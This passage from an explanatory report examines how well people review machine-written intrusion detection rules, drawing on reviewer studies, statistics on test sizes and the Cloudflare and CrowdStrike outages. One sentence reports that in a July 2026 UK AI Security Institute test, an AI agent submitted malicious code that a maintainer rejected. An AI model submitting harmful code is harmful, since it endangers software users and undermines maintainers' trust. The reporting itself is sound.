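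On the other hand, the rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) released in January 2025. The team preferred models that run locally, partly because a company may not want to send details of its network to an outside service. The best current models are far more capable and would probably put the wrong port in a rule less often. It's harder to predict how easily reviewers would spot their remaining mistakes. If a model makes fewer obvious errors, a higher proportion of its errors could be subtle.

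### The same complaint about rules that people write

The survey included no human-written rules for comparison, so it can't show whether participants would have judged a colleague's rules less harshly. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) provide some of the missing context in *Alert Alchemy*. Between June 2020 and March 2022, they interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations about writing, buying and managing intrusion detection rules.

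Every organisation that used rules from outside suppliers complained about their quality, mainly because the rules produced so many false positives. One analyst found that paid rule sets contained attackers' addresses that were three or four years out of date. Machine-written rules are therefore not the only ones that are too general. Language models may be more likely than engineers to attach a message about one protocol to logic for another, since an engineer who had just studied the attack would probably not confuse the two, but neither study tested this.

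The interviews also show that the objection to the general SMB rule was realistic. A supplier had sent one security company a rule that raised an alert whenever it saw SMB1, the obsolete version of the protocol. The rule made sense because attackers can exploit SMB1, but many businesses still used it legitimately. One employee recalled that the rule "broke everything" when the company put it into production. A colleague explained that a flood of alerts can overwhelm the SOC's database as well as its analysts.

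Vermeer and colleagues recorded what the interviewees considered when they judged a rule. All 17 mentioned how specific it was and how many alerts it produced, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named false negatives as a main concern. The way SOCs work helps to explain this imbalance. Analysts have to deal with every false alarm, whereas a missed attack produces no alert and may never be discovered. The organisations also had hardly any way to use missed attacks to improve their rules.

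One of the three who worried about false negatives worked in incident response, where people deal with the consequences when detection fails. This reviewer considered missed attacks the most serious failure and false positives "not that bad". The faults a reviewer looks for probably depend on which failures cause trouble in their own job.

Participants in the newer survey also warned repeatedly about rules matching harmless traffic, though one wanted a rule to search further into each message, which would help it catch more attacks. A reviewer who always asks for a narrower rule can cause it to miss attacks. The published rule for the Jira flaw was already too narrow to catch an attacker who went up only one folder. One interviewee said a rule has to be specific enough to avoid false positives but not so specific that it misses variants.

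One experienced rule writer told the researchers that it was "very hard to classify a rule as good or bad" from the rule alone, and that it had to be tested on real traffic. All the organisations that wrote their own rules tested them this way before deployment. Participants in the 2026 survey seem to have wanted testing too. They rated a tool for testing rules among the most useful parts of the system, and one asked to see how the rules performed on recordings of attacks.

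### Experiments with known faults

Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss faults only if they know where the faults are. In experiments on ordinary software, they plant the faults themselves, so they can count the ones reviewers miss. Most participants are software developers rather than security engineers, and they review program code rather than detection rules.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. One version was open to SQL injection, and 52 of the 80 people who received it (65%) found the flaw. The other version accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit. Only 14 of 66 people (21%) found that flaw.

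Both flaws occur because the program fails to check what a user enters. SQL injection has a recognisable pattern that appears in textbooks, but to find the second flaw, a reviewer has to imagine how someone might abuse the program. This difference probably matters for detection rules too. A reviewer may recognise an overly general pattern because they have seen many like it, yet fail to think of an unusual request that would get past the rule.

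The researchers then told the 80 people who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but didn't describe it. After another look, 20 found it and 60 did not. Some had spotted an ordinary programming bug that the researchers had also planted, and assumed it was the vulnerability. A reviewer who finds one real fault in a rule could make the same mistake and send the rule back with a worse fault still in it.

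A second experiment tested whether better instructions would help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. An error could write a user's unencrypted password to a log file, and the program protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions, some were told to look for security problems, and others also received a security checklist, which had either 22 items or just seven that were all relevant to the code.

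| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The groups told to look for security problems found about 54% of the flaws, compared with 12% for the group without that instruction, or about four and a half times as many. The paper describes the instructed participants as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

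The checklists gave no benefit that the researchers could distinguish from chance, even when the list was short and two of its items pointed towards the planted flaws. Participants' explanations suggest this may be because some read the list only after finishing the review and some lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One participant had considered the choice of MD5 and decided it was a good one. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the right line of a rule, but it doesn't supply the knowledge of SMB needed to see that the protocol is wrong.

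Years of professional experience did not predict success in either experiment. Developers who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code did better on some of the flaws. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password in the log. Security specialists may do much better than these averages. Braz and colleagues tried out the task on two security engineers before the experiment, and both found both flaws, but two people are too few to estimate how often specialists would succeed.

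Reviewers can also stop code that is meant to do harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, a maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted. We cannot tell from one rejection how often other maintainers would do the same.

Telling security engineers to think about security when they review detection rules would probably achieve little, because they already do. They seem more likely to neglect missed attacks, which only three of the 17 professionals named as a main concern. A team could ask its reviewers to describe at least one way an attacker might exploit the flaw without triggering the rule. The 2022 experiment gives some reason to expect that redirecting reviewers' attention would help, but it did not test this instruction or use detection rules. A team could test the instruction by planting rules with known gaps among the candidates and comparing how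 many of the gaps reviewers catch with and without it.

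## Which faults cannot be seen by reading a rule?

Some faults in a detection rule are not visible in its text because they depend on the traffic the rule checks, the attacks people try later, the other rules already running, or the way the system records a request. A reviewer who understands every condition in a rule can still approve it with one of these faults. The experiments with planted faults used only faults in the code, all of which a good enough reader could have found.

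### The same rule in different traffic

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule examines 10 million requests, of which 100 are attacks. It marks 99 of the attacks and only one harmless request in 10,000, or about 1,000 in all. Its precision is 99 ÷ 1,099, or about 9%, so an analyst who investigates its alerts will find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven. In general:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

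Here b is the base rate of attacks, d is the share of attacks the rule marks, and f is the share of harmless requests it marks. A reviewer can't learn any of these numbers by reading the rule. An experienced reader can often tell that one rule is narrower than another, but not whether a rule will mark one harmless request in 10,000 or one in a million. In this example, precision would be 9% at the first rate and 91% at the second.

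Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a similar case, a small network with about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both intrusions and raises one false alarm a day, two out of three alerts are genuine, but this requires a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alerts are genuine. Catching more intrusions makes much less difference. With one false alarm a day, 58% of alerts are still genuine if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson assumed these frequencies instead of measuring them, but the argument applies wherever attacks are rare. He concluded that designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, because almost any detector looks good when its false alarms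 are given as a percentage of all events.

Harmless traffic also differs between organisations. *Ruling the Unruly* describes a rule that raises an alert whenever a computer inside the network sends a web request labelled "Go-http-client". Programs written in the Go language use this label by default. Some malware leaves it unchanged, but so do some harmless programs, and a single one can set off an alert with every request. The rule could raise few alerts at one company and too many to be usable at another, depending on what software the staff have installed.

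Rules that match a JA3 hash give a reader even less information. The hash is a string of characters computed from the way a program sets up an encrypted connection. A reader can't tell from the string whether only one family of malware produces it or a popular browser does too. Rule designers told the researchers that it can be hard to find out how common a hash is in harmless traffic.

Even what counts as a false positive can depend on where the rule runs. Another rule in the study marks requests for the administrator's page of ColdFusion, Adobe's software for building websites. Most of its false positives came from requests to servers that didn't run ColdFusion, where they could not have succeeded. Many of those requests may well have been hostile, but the security provider in the study counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack had worked. A SOC that wanted to know about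 every attempt would rate the same rule much higher.

Rule writers often discover such problems only after they release a rule. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules that search computers' activity logs. The rules came from Sigma, a community project, and from a collection published by the software company Splunk. About 56% of them later had their detection logic changed. Among those, the median time to the first change was 61 days in Sigma and 147 days in Splunk's collection.

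Some of these changes were responses to new attack methods or log formats rather than corrections. But roughly a quarter to a third of the rules alternated between edits to catch more attacks and edits to reduce false positives. This suggests that the right balance was hard to settle in advance, although Long and Evans relied partly on a language model to infer the reason for each change. Network rules seem to change less often, but that may be because nobody has checked them.

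A rule can also become faulty without any change to its text. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version of his paper, Axelsson (1999) warns designers against any condition that might match harmless activity, including activity that doesn't exist yet. No reviewer can fully check a rule against future activity. For example, a company might update its mobile app next month, and the new version might send requests that match a rule approved today.

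### How little three harmless requests can show

A test can supply some of what the text lacks, but only if it is large enough. RuleForge's ten-request test includes only three harmless requests and allows two errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule marks every attack but also half of all harmless look-alikes, meaning ordinary requests that resemble the attack. If the three harmless requests in the test are look-alikes, the rule fails only when it marks all of them:

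chance of passing = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If one harmless request in 5,000 is a look-alike, this rule marks one harmless request in 10,000. At that rate, its precision would again be about 9% in traffic where attacks are as rare as in the first example.

A perfect result is only slightly more informative. A rule that flags a share p of harmless requests gets three in a row right with probability (1 − p)³. This is 5% when p is about 63%, so three correct results can't rule out any error rate below that at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a rule that catches all seven malicious requests might still miss up to 35% of such attacks.

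Retries make the test even easier to pass. Suppose a rule marks 80% of look-alikes and passes the test 49% of the time. If the generating model revised it without improving it, and each version faced fresh requests, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of five versions passed. Real revisions should do better, since the model receives feedback, but a pass on the fifth attempt is still weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

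A test's harmless requests also have to include some that resemble attacks. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerability's description may contain example attacks but doesn't contain similar harmless requests. The language model has to invent them, and it may invent requests that no sensible rule would flag.

If a rule makes no errors on a large sample of n harmless requests, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. Showing that a rule marks fewer than one harmless request in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless requests without an error, and showing that it marks fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million.

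Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *GRIDAI*, tested a system that uses language models to write and repair rules for Suricata, a network monitor similar to Snort. Its rules produced no false alarms on more than 18,000 harmless samples, far more samples than most tests of this kind use. By the shortcut, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 6,000. At that rate, the rules would raise almost 1,700 false alarms in 10 million requests, and with 99 genuine alerts their precision would be under 6%. The calculation also assumes that the samples resemble the traffic the rules will be used on. Li and colleagues collected their samples during a cyber defence exercise, where the mix of harmless traffic may be quite different from an online shop's.

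### A bad sender is not proof of this attack

Amazon's sample of production traffic is easily large enough. But nobody has labelled the records as attacks or harmless requests, so RuleForge relies on the senders' reputations and passes a rule if more than 70% of their addresses are known to be malicious.

A sender's bad reputation doesn't show that a particular request exploits a particular CVE. Suppose the public example of an attack includes the default label of a popular scanning tool, and the generating model writes a rule that matches the label. The rule would mark every scan made with that tool as an attempt to exploit one particular flaw. It could still easily pass a check based on sender reputation, because people who scan the internet for weaknesses often use addresses with bad reputations.

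The mistake would matter because Amazon uses these rules to match suspicious events to specific CVEs. Analysts might conclude that attackers were suddenly interested in the flaw, and patch it before one that attackers were really using. An engineer might recognise the scanner's label in the rule, but if the rule matched a less familiar detail, the engineer would need to send the request to an isolated copy of the vulnerable software to see whether the attack worked.

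Reputation data can be wrong in the other direction too. An attacker who has just rented an address has no record, and an office or mobile network may have many users behind one address. A rule that matches 500 addresses will still pass if as many as 149 of them lack a bad reputation. The result does not show how many of those belong to customers and how many to unidentified attackers.

Chance also affects the result when there are few addresses. A rule should fail if only 60% of the senders it matches in the long run are known attackers, but with a sample of 10 addresses it would pass about 17% of the time.

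### Choosing one rule out of five

Selecting the best of RuleForge's five drafts makes a good rule more likely, but it can also give the reviewer a false impression of the chosen draft.

Suppose one of five candidate rules is good, the other four are faulty, and the judge model always picks the rule it scores highest. With an AUROC of 0.75, the judge scores the good rule above a given faulty rule three times out of four, but it picks the good rule only when that rule scores above all four faulty ones. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for good and faulty rules, the judge picks the good rule about 48% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.

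The judge therefore more than doubles the chance that the reviewer receives the good rule, but the reviewer would still receive a faulty one slightly more than half the time. The chance of receiving the good rule is higher than the 32% found by multiplying four separate chances of 75%, because the good rule has the same score in all four comparisons. If it beats one rival, it is more likely to beat the others.

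The 48% depends on the AUROC, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. Over that range, the good rule's chance of being chosen would run from about 35% to 64%. The judge may also do worse on this task than on the one Amazon measured. If the 100 rules in Amazon's test covered many different flaws, part of the judge's score might have come from recognising which flaws were easy to detect, which wouldn't help it choose among five rules for the same flaw.

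The five candidate rules may not differ much either. Garg and colleagues vary the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, between 0.7 and 0.9. The same template provides the facts for all five rules, so they may all share a gap like the one in the Jira rule, in which case choosing among them won't remove it.

Selecting the rule with the highest test score also inflates that score, because each score depends partly on luck and the top-scoring rule has usually had good luck. If five equally good rules each deserve a score of 0.70, and the test has a typical error of 0.10 either way, the highest of the five scores will average about 0.82. With 25 such rules, the highest score will average about 0.90, although none of the rules is any better.

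Retesting the winner on fresh data corrects this, because the luck in the old score doesn't carry over. In the example, the winner's second score would average 0.70. A reviewer who sees only the first score can't correct it by reading the rule, and is even less likely to suspect a problem if the screen doesn't show how many candidates lost.

### Attacks that nobody tried in the test

A test shows only whether the rule catches the attacks included in it. The ColdFusion rule checks one address, although the security advisory behind it lists three. A careful reviewer might find the other two by opening the advisory, but nobody can look up variants that attackers have not yet invented. Axelsson describes an evaluation done for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which intrusion detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

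GRIDAI's results look much better, but they show how a test can hide missing variants. Its rules detected 206 of 216 attack samples (95%) from the cyber defence exercise. Li and colleagues found those samples by searching the exercise's traffic with an existing public set of Suricata rules, so the test excluded any attack that the public rules missed. The 95% measures how well GRIDAI's rules reproduce the coverage of the public ones and gives little information about attacks that neither set would catch.

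A rule repaired to catch a new variant of an attack may stop catching the original. GRIDAI guards against this by keeping a sample attack for each rule and testing every repair on both the old sample and the new one. Without the stored samples, the detection rate fell from 95% to 87%. A reviewer who compares the old and new text may think the repair only widens the rule, when running the original attack again would show that the rule no longer matches it.

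A rule is occasionally more useful than its text suggests. *Ruling the Unruly* describes a rule, last updated in 2014, that detects the made-up internet names a family of malware called Zeus uses to contact its operators. The rule later helped reveal an infection by different malware that generated names in a similar way. Only 791 of the provider's approximately 281,000 rules meant to prompt an investigation raised an alert during the study, so a long period without alerts doesn't show that a rule is useless.

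Someone may also publish a description or demonstration of an attack to mislead the people and models that base rules and tests on it.

### Rules that are already running

A reviewer at an approval gate usually sees one candidate rule, but analysts deal with the combined output of all the rules. Suppose a company runs 1,000 rules, and each flags one harmless request in a million. Any of them would look excellent on its own, but if they all flag different requests, together they flag one harmless request in 1,000.

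If the rules mark the same requests instead, analysts get duplicate alerts. Li and colleagues measured this by switching off GRIDAI's ability to repair existing rules, so it wrote a new rule for every attack sample.

| Result on attacks from the defence exercise | With repair | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 27 | 73 |
| Attacks detected | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Total alerts | 236 | 885 |
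| Duplicate alerts | 12.7% | 66.8% |
| Harmless samples marked | 0% | 1.4% |

The extra rules added a lot of work but did not improve detection. Yet each had passed a format check and correctly marked the attack it was written for, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time might have had no reason to object. To spot the duplication, the reviewer would have had to compare each candidate with the rules already in place.

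Rule names don't reliably show which rules overlap. Li and colleagues found two public rules that covered different situations but looked for the same text, `<?php`, which marks the start of PHP code. GRIDAI wrote a single rule that detected both kinds of attack. A person could find that pair by searching for the shared text, but two rules can also flag the same requests for different reasons. Running both rules on the same traffic and comparing their matches would reveal this overlap.

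### What the system actually records

A detection rule usually checks a record of an event, and the record may differ from what the attacker sent. RuleForge's rules run on logs that Amazon has converted from several formats into the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), so that the same kind of information always has the same field name.

The conversion matters for the Jira rule because web addresses can also represent a slash as `%2F`. If an attacker sends `..%2F..%2F`, the Jira server may decode it and go up two folders, but the rule catches the attack only if Amazon's system decodes the text before applying the rule. The engineer reads the same JSON whether or not Amazon's system does this.

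Some rules also contain names whose meaning is stored elsewhere. Splunk's official rules use macros, which are short names for longer conditions. The macro `process_cmd`, for example, can stand for the condition that the program is `cmd.exe`, the Windows command prompt. Companies can define a macro differently, so the same approved text can behave differently at two companies. In *RulePilot*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the macros with standard definitions before comparing machine-written rules with the official ones. This made the comparison fair but removed a difficulty that reviewers face in practice.

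RulePilot uses a language model to turn plain descriptions of attacks into searches for Splunk. Wang and colleagues found that language models understood the descriptions well but had difficulty choosing the right log fields and handling conditions, so they recommend that a person check each rule. They tested the rules on 229,968 log records from 61 simulated attacks, and for several types of attack, every record the rules marked was a correct match. All the records came from one Windows computer in a controlled environment. A company with thousands of employees would have far more varied activity, and its logs might use different field names.

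A faulty rule can easily seem right. One of RulePilot's published examples is meant to detect someone who creates a password for an Amazon cloud account and then logs in within five minutes. The paper presents it, after an expert review, as better than a rule GPT-4o wrote alone, which didn't check that the login came after the new password. But as printed, RulePilot's rule keeps only records in which `eventName` is both `CreateLoginProfile` and `ConsoleLogin`. Each record has a single event name by that point in the search, so the rule would never find anything.

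This fault is in the text, and a reader who knows Splunk well could find it. Someone without that knowledge could find it by running the search once on a new password followed by a login. A trial run also tests the software that will execute the rule, which can fail even when the rule is correct.

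## Why have security updates that passed their checks still caused outages?

A faulty detection rule usually wastes analysts' time or misses an attack. A security update can also overload or crash the software that runs it. If that software runs on customers' computers or sits in front of their websites, the computers or websites stop working too. Cloudflare took down many of its customers' websites while changing its firewall in July 2019 and again in December 2025. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In all three cases, staff had followed the company's normal procedure.

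### The firewall rule of July 2019

On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer made a small change to the firewall rules that detect cross-site scripting. According to *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), the change had written plans for releasing and reversing it, and a reviewer approved it before the engineer merged it at 13:31 UTC. Six minutes later, an automated system built the rules and tested them on a large collection of web requests, including both requests the firewall should block and requests it should allow. The tests passed, and the system began deploying the rules at 13:42.

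Cloudflare meant to run the new rule in log-only mode, which it calls "simulate" mode. The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. The part that caused the trouble simplifies to `.*.*=.*`. The dot stands for any character, and the star means "any number of these, including none". The pattern therefore matches any text, then any more text, then an equals sign, then any text.

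Either of the first two pieces can match any text, so there are many ways to divide the same characters between them. The firewall's search engine tried these divisions one at a time, a process called backtracking. With the text `x=x`, it goes like this:

1. The first piece takes all three characters, which leaves no equals sign to find.
2. The engine backs up. The first piece takes `x=` and the second takes the last `x`, so again nothing is left.
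3. The second piece gives up its `x`, but the engine needs an equals sign there.
4. The first piece takes only the first `x`, and the second takes `=x`. Nothing is left.
5. The second piece takes only `=`, and the next character is an `x`.
6. The second piece takes nothing. The next character is the equals sign, and the pattern matches.

Each attempt involves several operations, and Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps for these three characters. With 20 x's after the equals sign, the count rises to 555. Text with no equals sign is worse, because the engine has to try every division from every starting point before it can give up. For a text of n characters:

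attempts = (n + 1) × (n + 2) × (n + 3) ÷ 6

This gives 1,771 attempts for 20 characters, for which Graham-Cumming counts 4,067 steps, and about 168 million attempts for 1,000 characters. The rule's full pattern first had to find something like a digit, a closing bracket or a quotation mark. That reduces the number of starting points, but web requests contain many such characters.

Log-only mode didn't help because a rule has to run, and use the processor, before it can record a match.

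Cloudflare's system for distributing settings usually reached every machine in its network, across more than 180 cities, in about 2.3 seconds. Soon after it sent out a change to the firewall rules, the processors that handled web traffic were almost fully occupied, the network lost 80% of its traffic, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page. Cloudflare released other software first to a location that only employees used, then to a few non-paying customers, then to three test locations, and then worldwide, a process that could take days. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, although this change wasn't urgent.

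Cloudflare's first alarm came three minutes after the deployment began, and some staff suspected an attack. Staff identified the firewall as the cause at 14:00 and soon proposed switching it off worldwide. They couldn't log in to the control panel because the login system depended on the network that had failed, so they had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal at 14:09, 27 minutes after the deployment began. Customers then had no firewall until 14:52, though Cloudflare's other protections still worked.

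A careful reader could have seen this fault, because an engineer who knows how backtracking works would be suspicious of two `.*` pieces in a row. After the outage, Cloudflare's staff looked for similar patterns by reading all 3,868 of the firewall's managed rules. But a reader could not have judged from the rule's text how much damage the pattern would do. A limit on the firewall's processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while trying to make the firewall use less processing power.

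Cloudflare could also have caught the fault by testing processor use, but only with real traffic or requests designed to cause heavy backtracking. Timing the existing tests would not have revealed it, because they took no longer than usual with the new rule. Since the overload appeared within minutes worldwide, a trial at the employees' location would probably have been enough.

### CrowdStrike's missing value

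CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The update added two rules about how Windows programs exchange data, including through channels called named pipes.

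CrowdStrike's engineers write these rules by filling in a template with a fixed set of fields. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file defining this template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor didn't need the missing value until one of the new rules required a specific match in that field.

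The next time Windows reported activity of this kind, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It treated the data past the end of the list as a memory address and tried to read from that address, which wasn't valid. Windows would normally close an ordinary program that did this, but this code was running in the kernel, so Windows itself crashed.

The mismatch had survived several checks since the sensor's release in February.

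| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases during development | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value in every field |
| Four earlier rules in live use from March and April | None used the 21st field |
| Automatic validation of the July rules | The validator compared the rules with the file that listed 21 fields |

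The stress test put a heavy load on the sensor by using a rule that matched any value, so it could not show that a value was missing. The validator compared the rule with the definition file but never ran it in the sensor, so a condition on the 21st field appeared valid. RuleForge's automated checks have a similar weakness because most of them rely on the same template as the rule.

Neither of CrowdStrike's reviews mentions a person who approved the finished rules. According to the preliminary review, CrowdStrike released them because of the March test, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024), Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, called the release a standard process that the company carried out 10 to 12 times a day.

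CrowdStrike released the update to all customers in one session at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations such as hospitals and airlines. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones. Members of the House committee put business losses at more than $5 billion, according to The Washington Times (2024).

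Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it received the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had recovered to just over 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and to about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation, by 29 July.

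Even a careful reader of the two rules would almost certainly have missed this fault, because the rule that triggered it used a field the template offered, in the way the template allowed. To find the fault by reading, a reviewer would have had to open the sensor's source code and count the values the sensor supplied. Loading the rule onto one Windows test computer and opening a named pipe should have revealed it in minutes.

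### A test tool switched off in December 2025

Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 began with its response to React2Shell. Cloudflare's firewall kept only 128 kilobytes of each request's body in memory for inspection, while Next.js, a popular toolkit built on React, accepted up to 1 megabyte by default. An attacker could presumably have placed the malicious part beyond the point where the firewall stopped reading. Cloudflare started raising its limit to 1 megabyte through its gradual release system.

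During the release, staff noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They turned it off because, according to Cloudflare (2025), they didn't need it at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic. They made this second change through a different system, which sent settings to every server within seconds.

The tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run another set of rules, in this case the test rules. To turn the rule off, staff used a killswitch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule.

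The killswitch worked, and the firewall skipped the test rules. The next piece of code tried to store the results of the "execute" rule in a record that the firewall normally creates when it runs the rule. Since the firewall had skipped the rule, the record didn't exist. The code stopped with an error, and Cloudflare returned an error message to the visitor instead of the website.

The change took effect at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. It affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its managed set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and almost every request to their sites failed. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after receiving automated alerts, and reversed the change at 09:11. Traffic recovered a minute later, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

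Someone who read only the change would have seen an instruction to turn off an unneeded test tool. The coding error was many years old and in a part of the software that the change did not touch, so a reviewer had little reason to open the file containing it. Cloudflare has published the faulty code, which is only three lines long, and a programmer who read it might well have noticed the problem by asking what would happen if the firewall had skipped the rule. Trying the killswitch on one server with the older software and the managed rules would have produced the error immediately.

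On the morning of the outage, Cloudflare was using its gradual release system for a larger inspection limit, which looked like the riskier of two changes. It did not use the system for the change that caused the outage, because that change looked too harmless to need it. A team that decides how much to check a change by how dangerous it looks could easily do the same.

### What the companies changed

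Both companies have since introduced staged rollouts for the kind of update that failed, though Cloudflare took longer. Soon after the 2019 outage, it restored the limit on processor use and finished inspecting its rules. According to Graham-Cumming, it also planned to measure every rule's performance by 19 July and to switch by the end of that month to a pattern-matching engine that doesn't backtrack. This kind of engine follows all possible matches at once, so it reads each character only once. Cloudflare also intended to release firewall rules in stages except during active attacks, but gave no date. It is unclear whether it completed all of these plans.

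Cloudflare acknowledged in December 2025 that it still had not applied staged rollouts to configuration changes in general, including the switch that turned off the test tool. Staff had also struggled again to reach the tools they needed during an outage, six years after the login failure of 2019.

CrowdStrike made its first repairs within days. By 27 July 2024, its build tools checked that the number of values matched the number of fields, and the company had written a fix to stop the sensor reading past the end of the list. It planned to send the fix to existing sensors by 9 August and add further checks to the validator by 19 August. It also began testing every new rule instead of only the first for each template.

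At the September 2024 hearing, Meyers described staged rollout as the primary change. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that CrowdStrike now released rules to gradually larger groups of customers and could withdraw them if a problem appeared. *House lawmakers press CrowdStrike exec on global outage* (Office of Rep. Luttrell, 2024) reports that the company also tested all of these updates internally before releasing them to early adopters.

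By the first anniversary of its outage, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the company had a new automated distribution system in place. The sensor could detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode, and customers could keep their computers on a particular version of the rules. Staying on an older version gives a hospital time to test an update but delays protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike still planned to test its products in individual customers' configurations. It had also promised to hire a chief resilience officer, and later announced the appointment of Amjad Hussain.

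Cloudflare responded to the December outage, and to another in November 2025, with a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". The company aimed to finish by the end of March 2026 and announced on 1 May that the work was complete. In most cases, it now releases internal configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps the old one where possible. Cloudflare also created backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April.

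Cloudflare's Code Orange programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Cloudflare (2026) traces the failure to a change, made as part of the programme, that automated the removal of customers' own internet addresses from its service. The company had considered the manual process risky.

Cloudflare has also written down its coding standards and uses AI systems to check code against them, with extra human review for anything they flag. It claims that enforcing these standards earlier would have stopped the coding errors behind both 2025 outages. That is plausible, but Cloudflare based some of the standards on those outages, so the claim is weak evidence of how well AI review will catch an unfamiliar fault.

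CrowdStrike and Cloudflare are the main sources for this section, and both have an interest in reassuring their customers. Their accounts are detailed enough to show what they built, but no one has independently tested how well it works.

### Has an AI-written rule caused an outage?

None of the three changes is known to have been written by an AI agent. An engineer wrote the 2019 pattern. Meyers told the House committee that AI made no decision in the process that released CrowdStrike's update, and Cloudflare does not mention an AI agent in its account of the December 2025 outage. The outages show the limits of checks on security content, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI agents make mistakes.

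The closest case is probably Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, which began with an automatically generated file. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. The model depends on this file, which lists the features the model should consider, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019*. A database query produced a new version every five minutes, and Cloudflare automatically sent it to all its machines.

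A change to database permissions at Cloudflare made a query return duplicate entries. These pushed a file past the size limit in Cloudflare's software, which then failed. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so the system alternated between producing good and bad files, and the network recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the system from producing and distributing the bad files. Cloudflare puts the total disruption at about two hours and ten minutes.

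An ordinary query wrote the file, so this was not an AI agent's mistake either, but it shows how automatically generated security content can fail when no person approves each version. Manual approval would hardly have been practical, because the query produced a new file every five minutes, or 288 a day. A simple check that rejected oversized files would have prevented this failure.

A series of outages in November 2026 led to speculation that AI was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* lists disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and United Airlines, among others, and a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The causes it reports include a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, an internal update at Apple and a network change at Microsoft that exposed a defect in an earlier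 fix. It does not attribute any of the outages to an AI-written rule or an automated response to an attack.

AI played an indirect part in some of the disruption. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the problems at banks and the National Security Agency to a rapid series of patches for flaws that AI had discovered. The institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that finding the flaws probably prevented worse trouble, but acknowledges that the facts about each outage are still incomplete.

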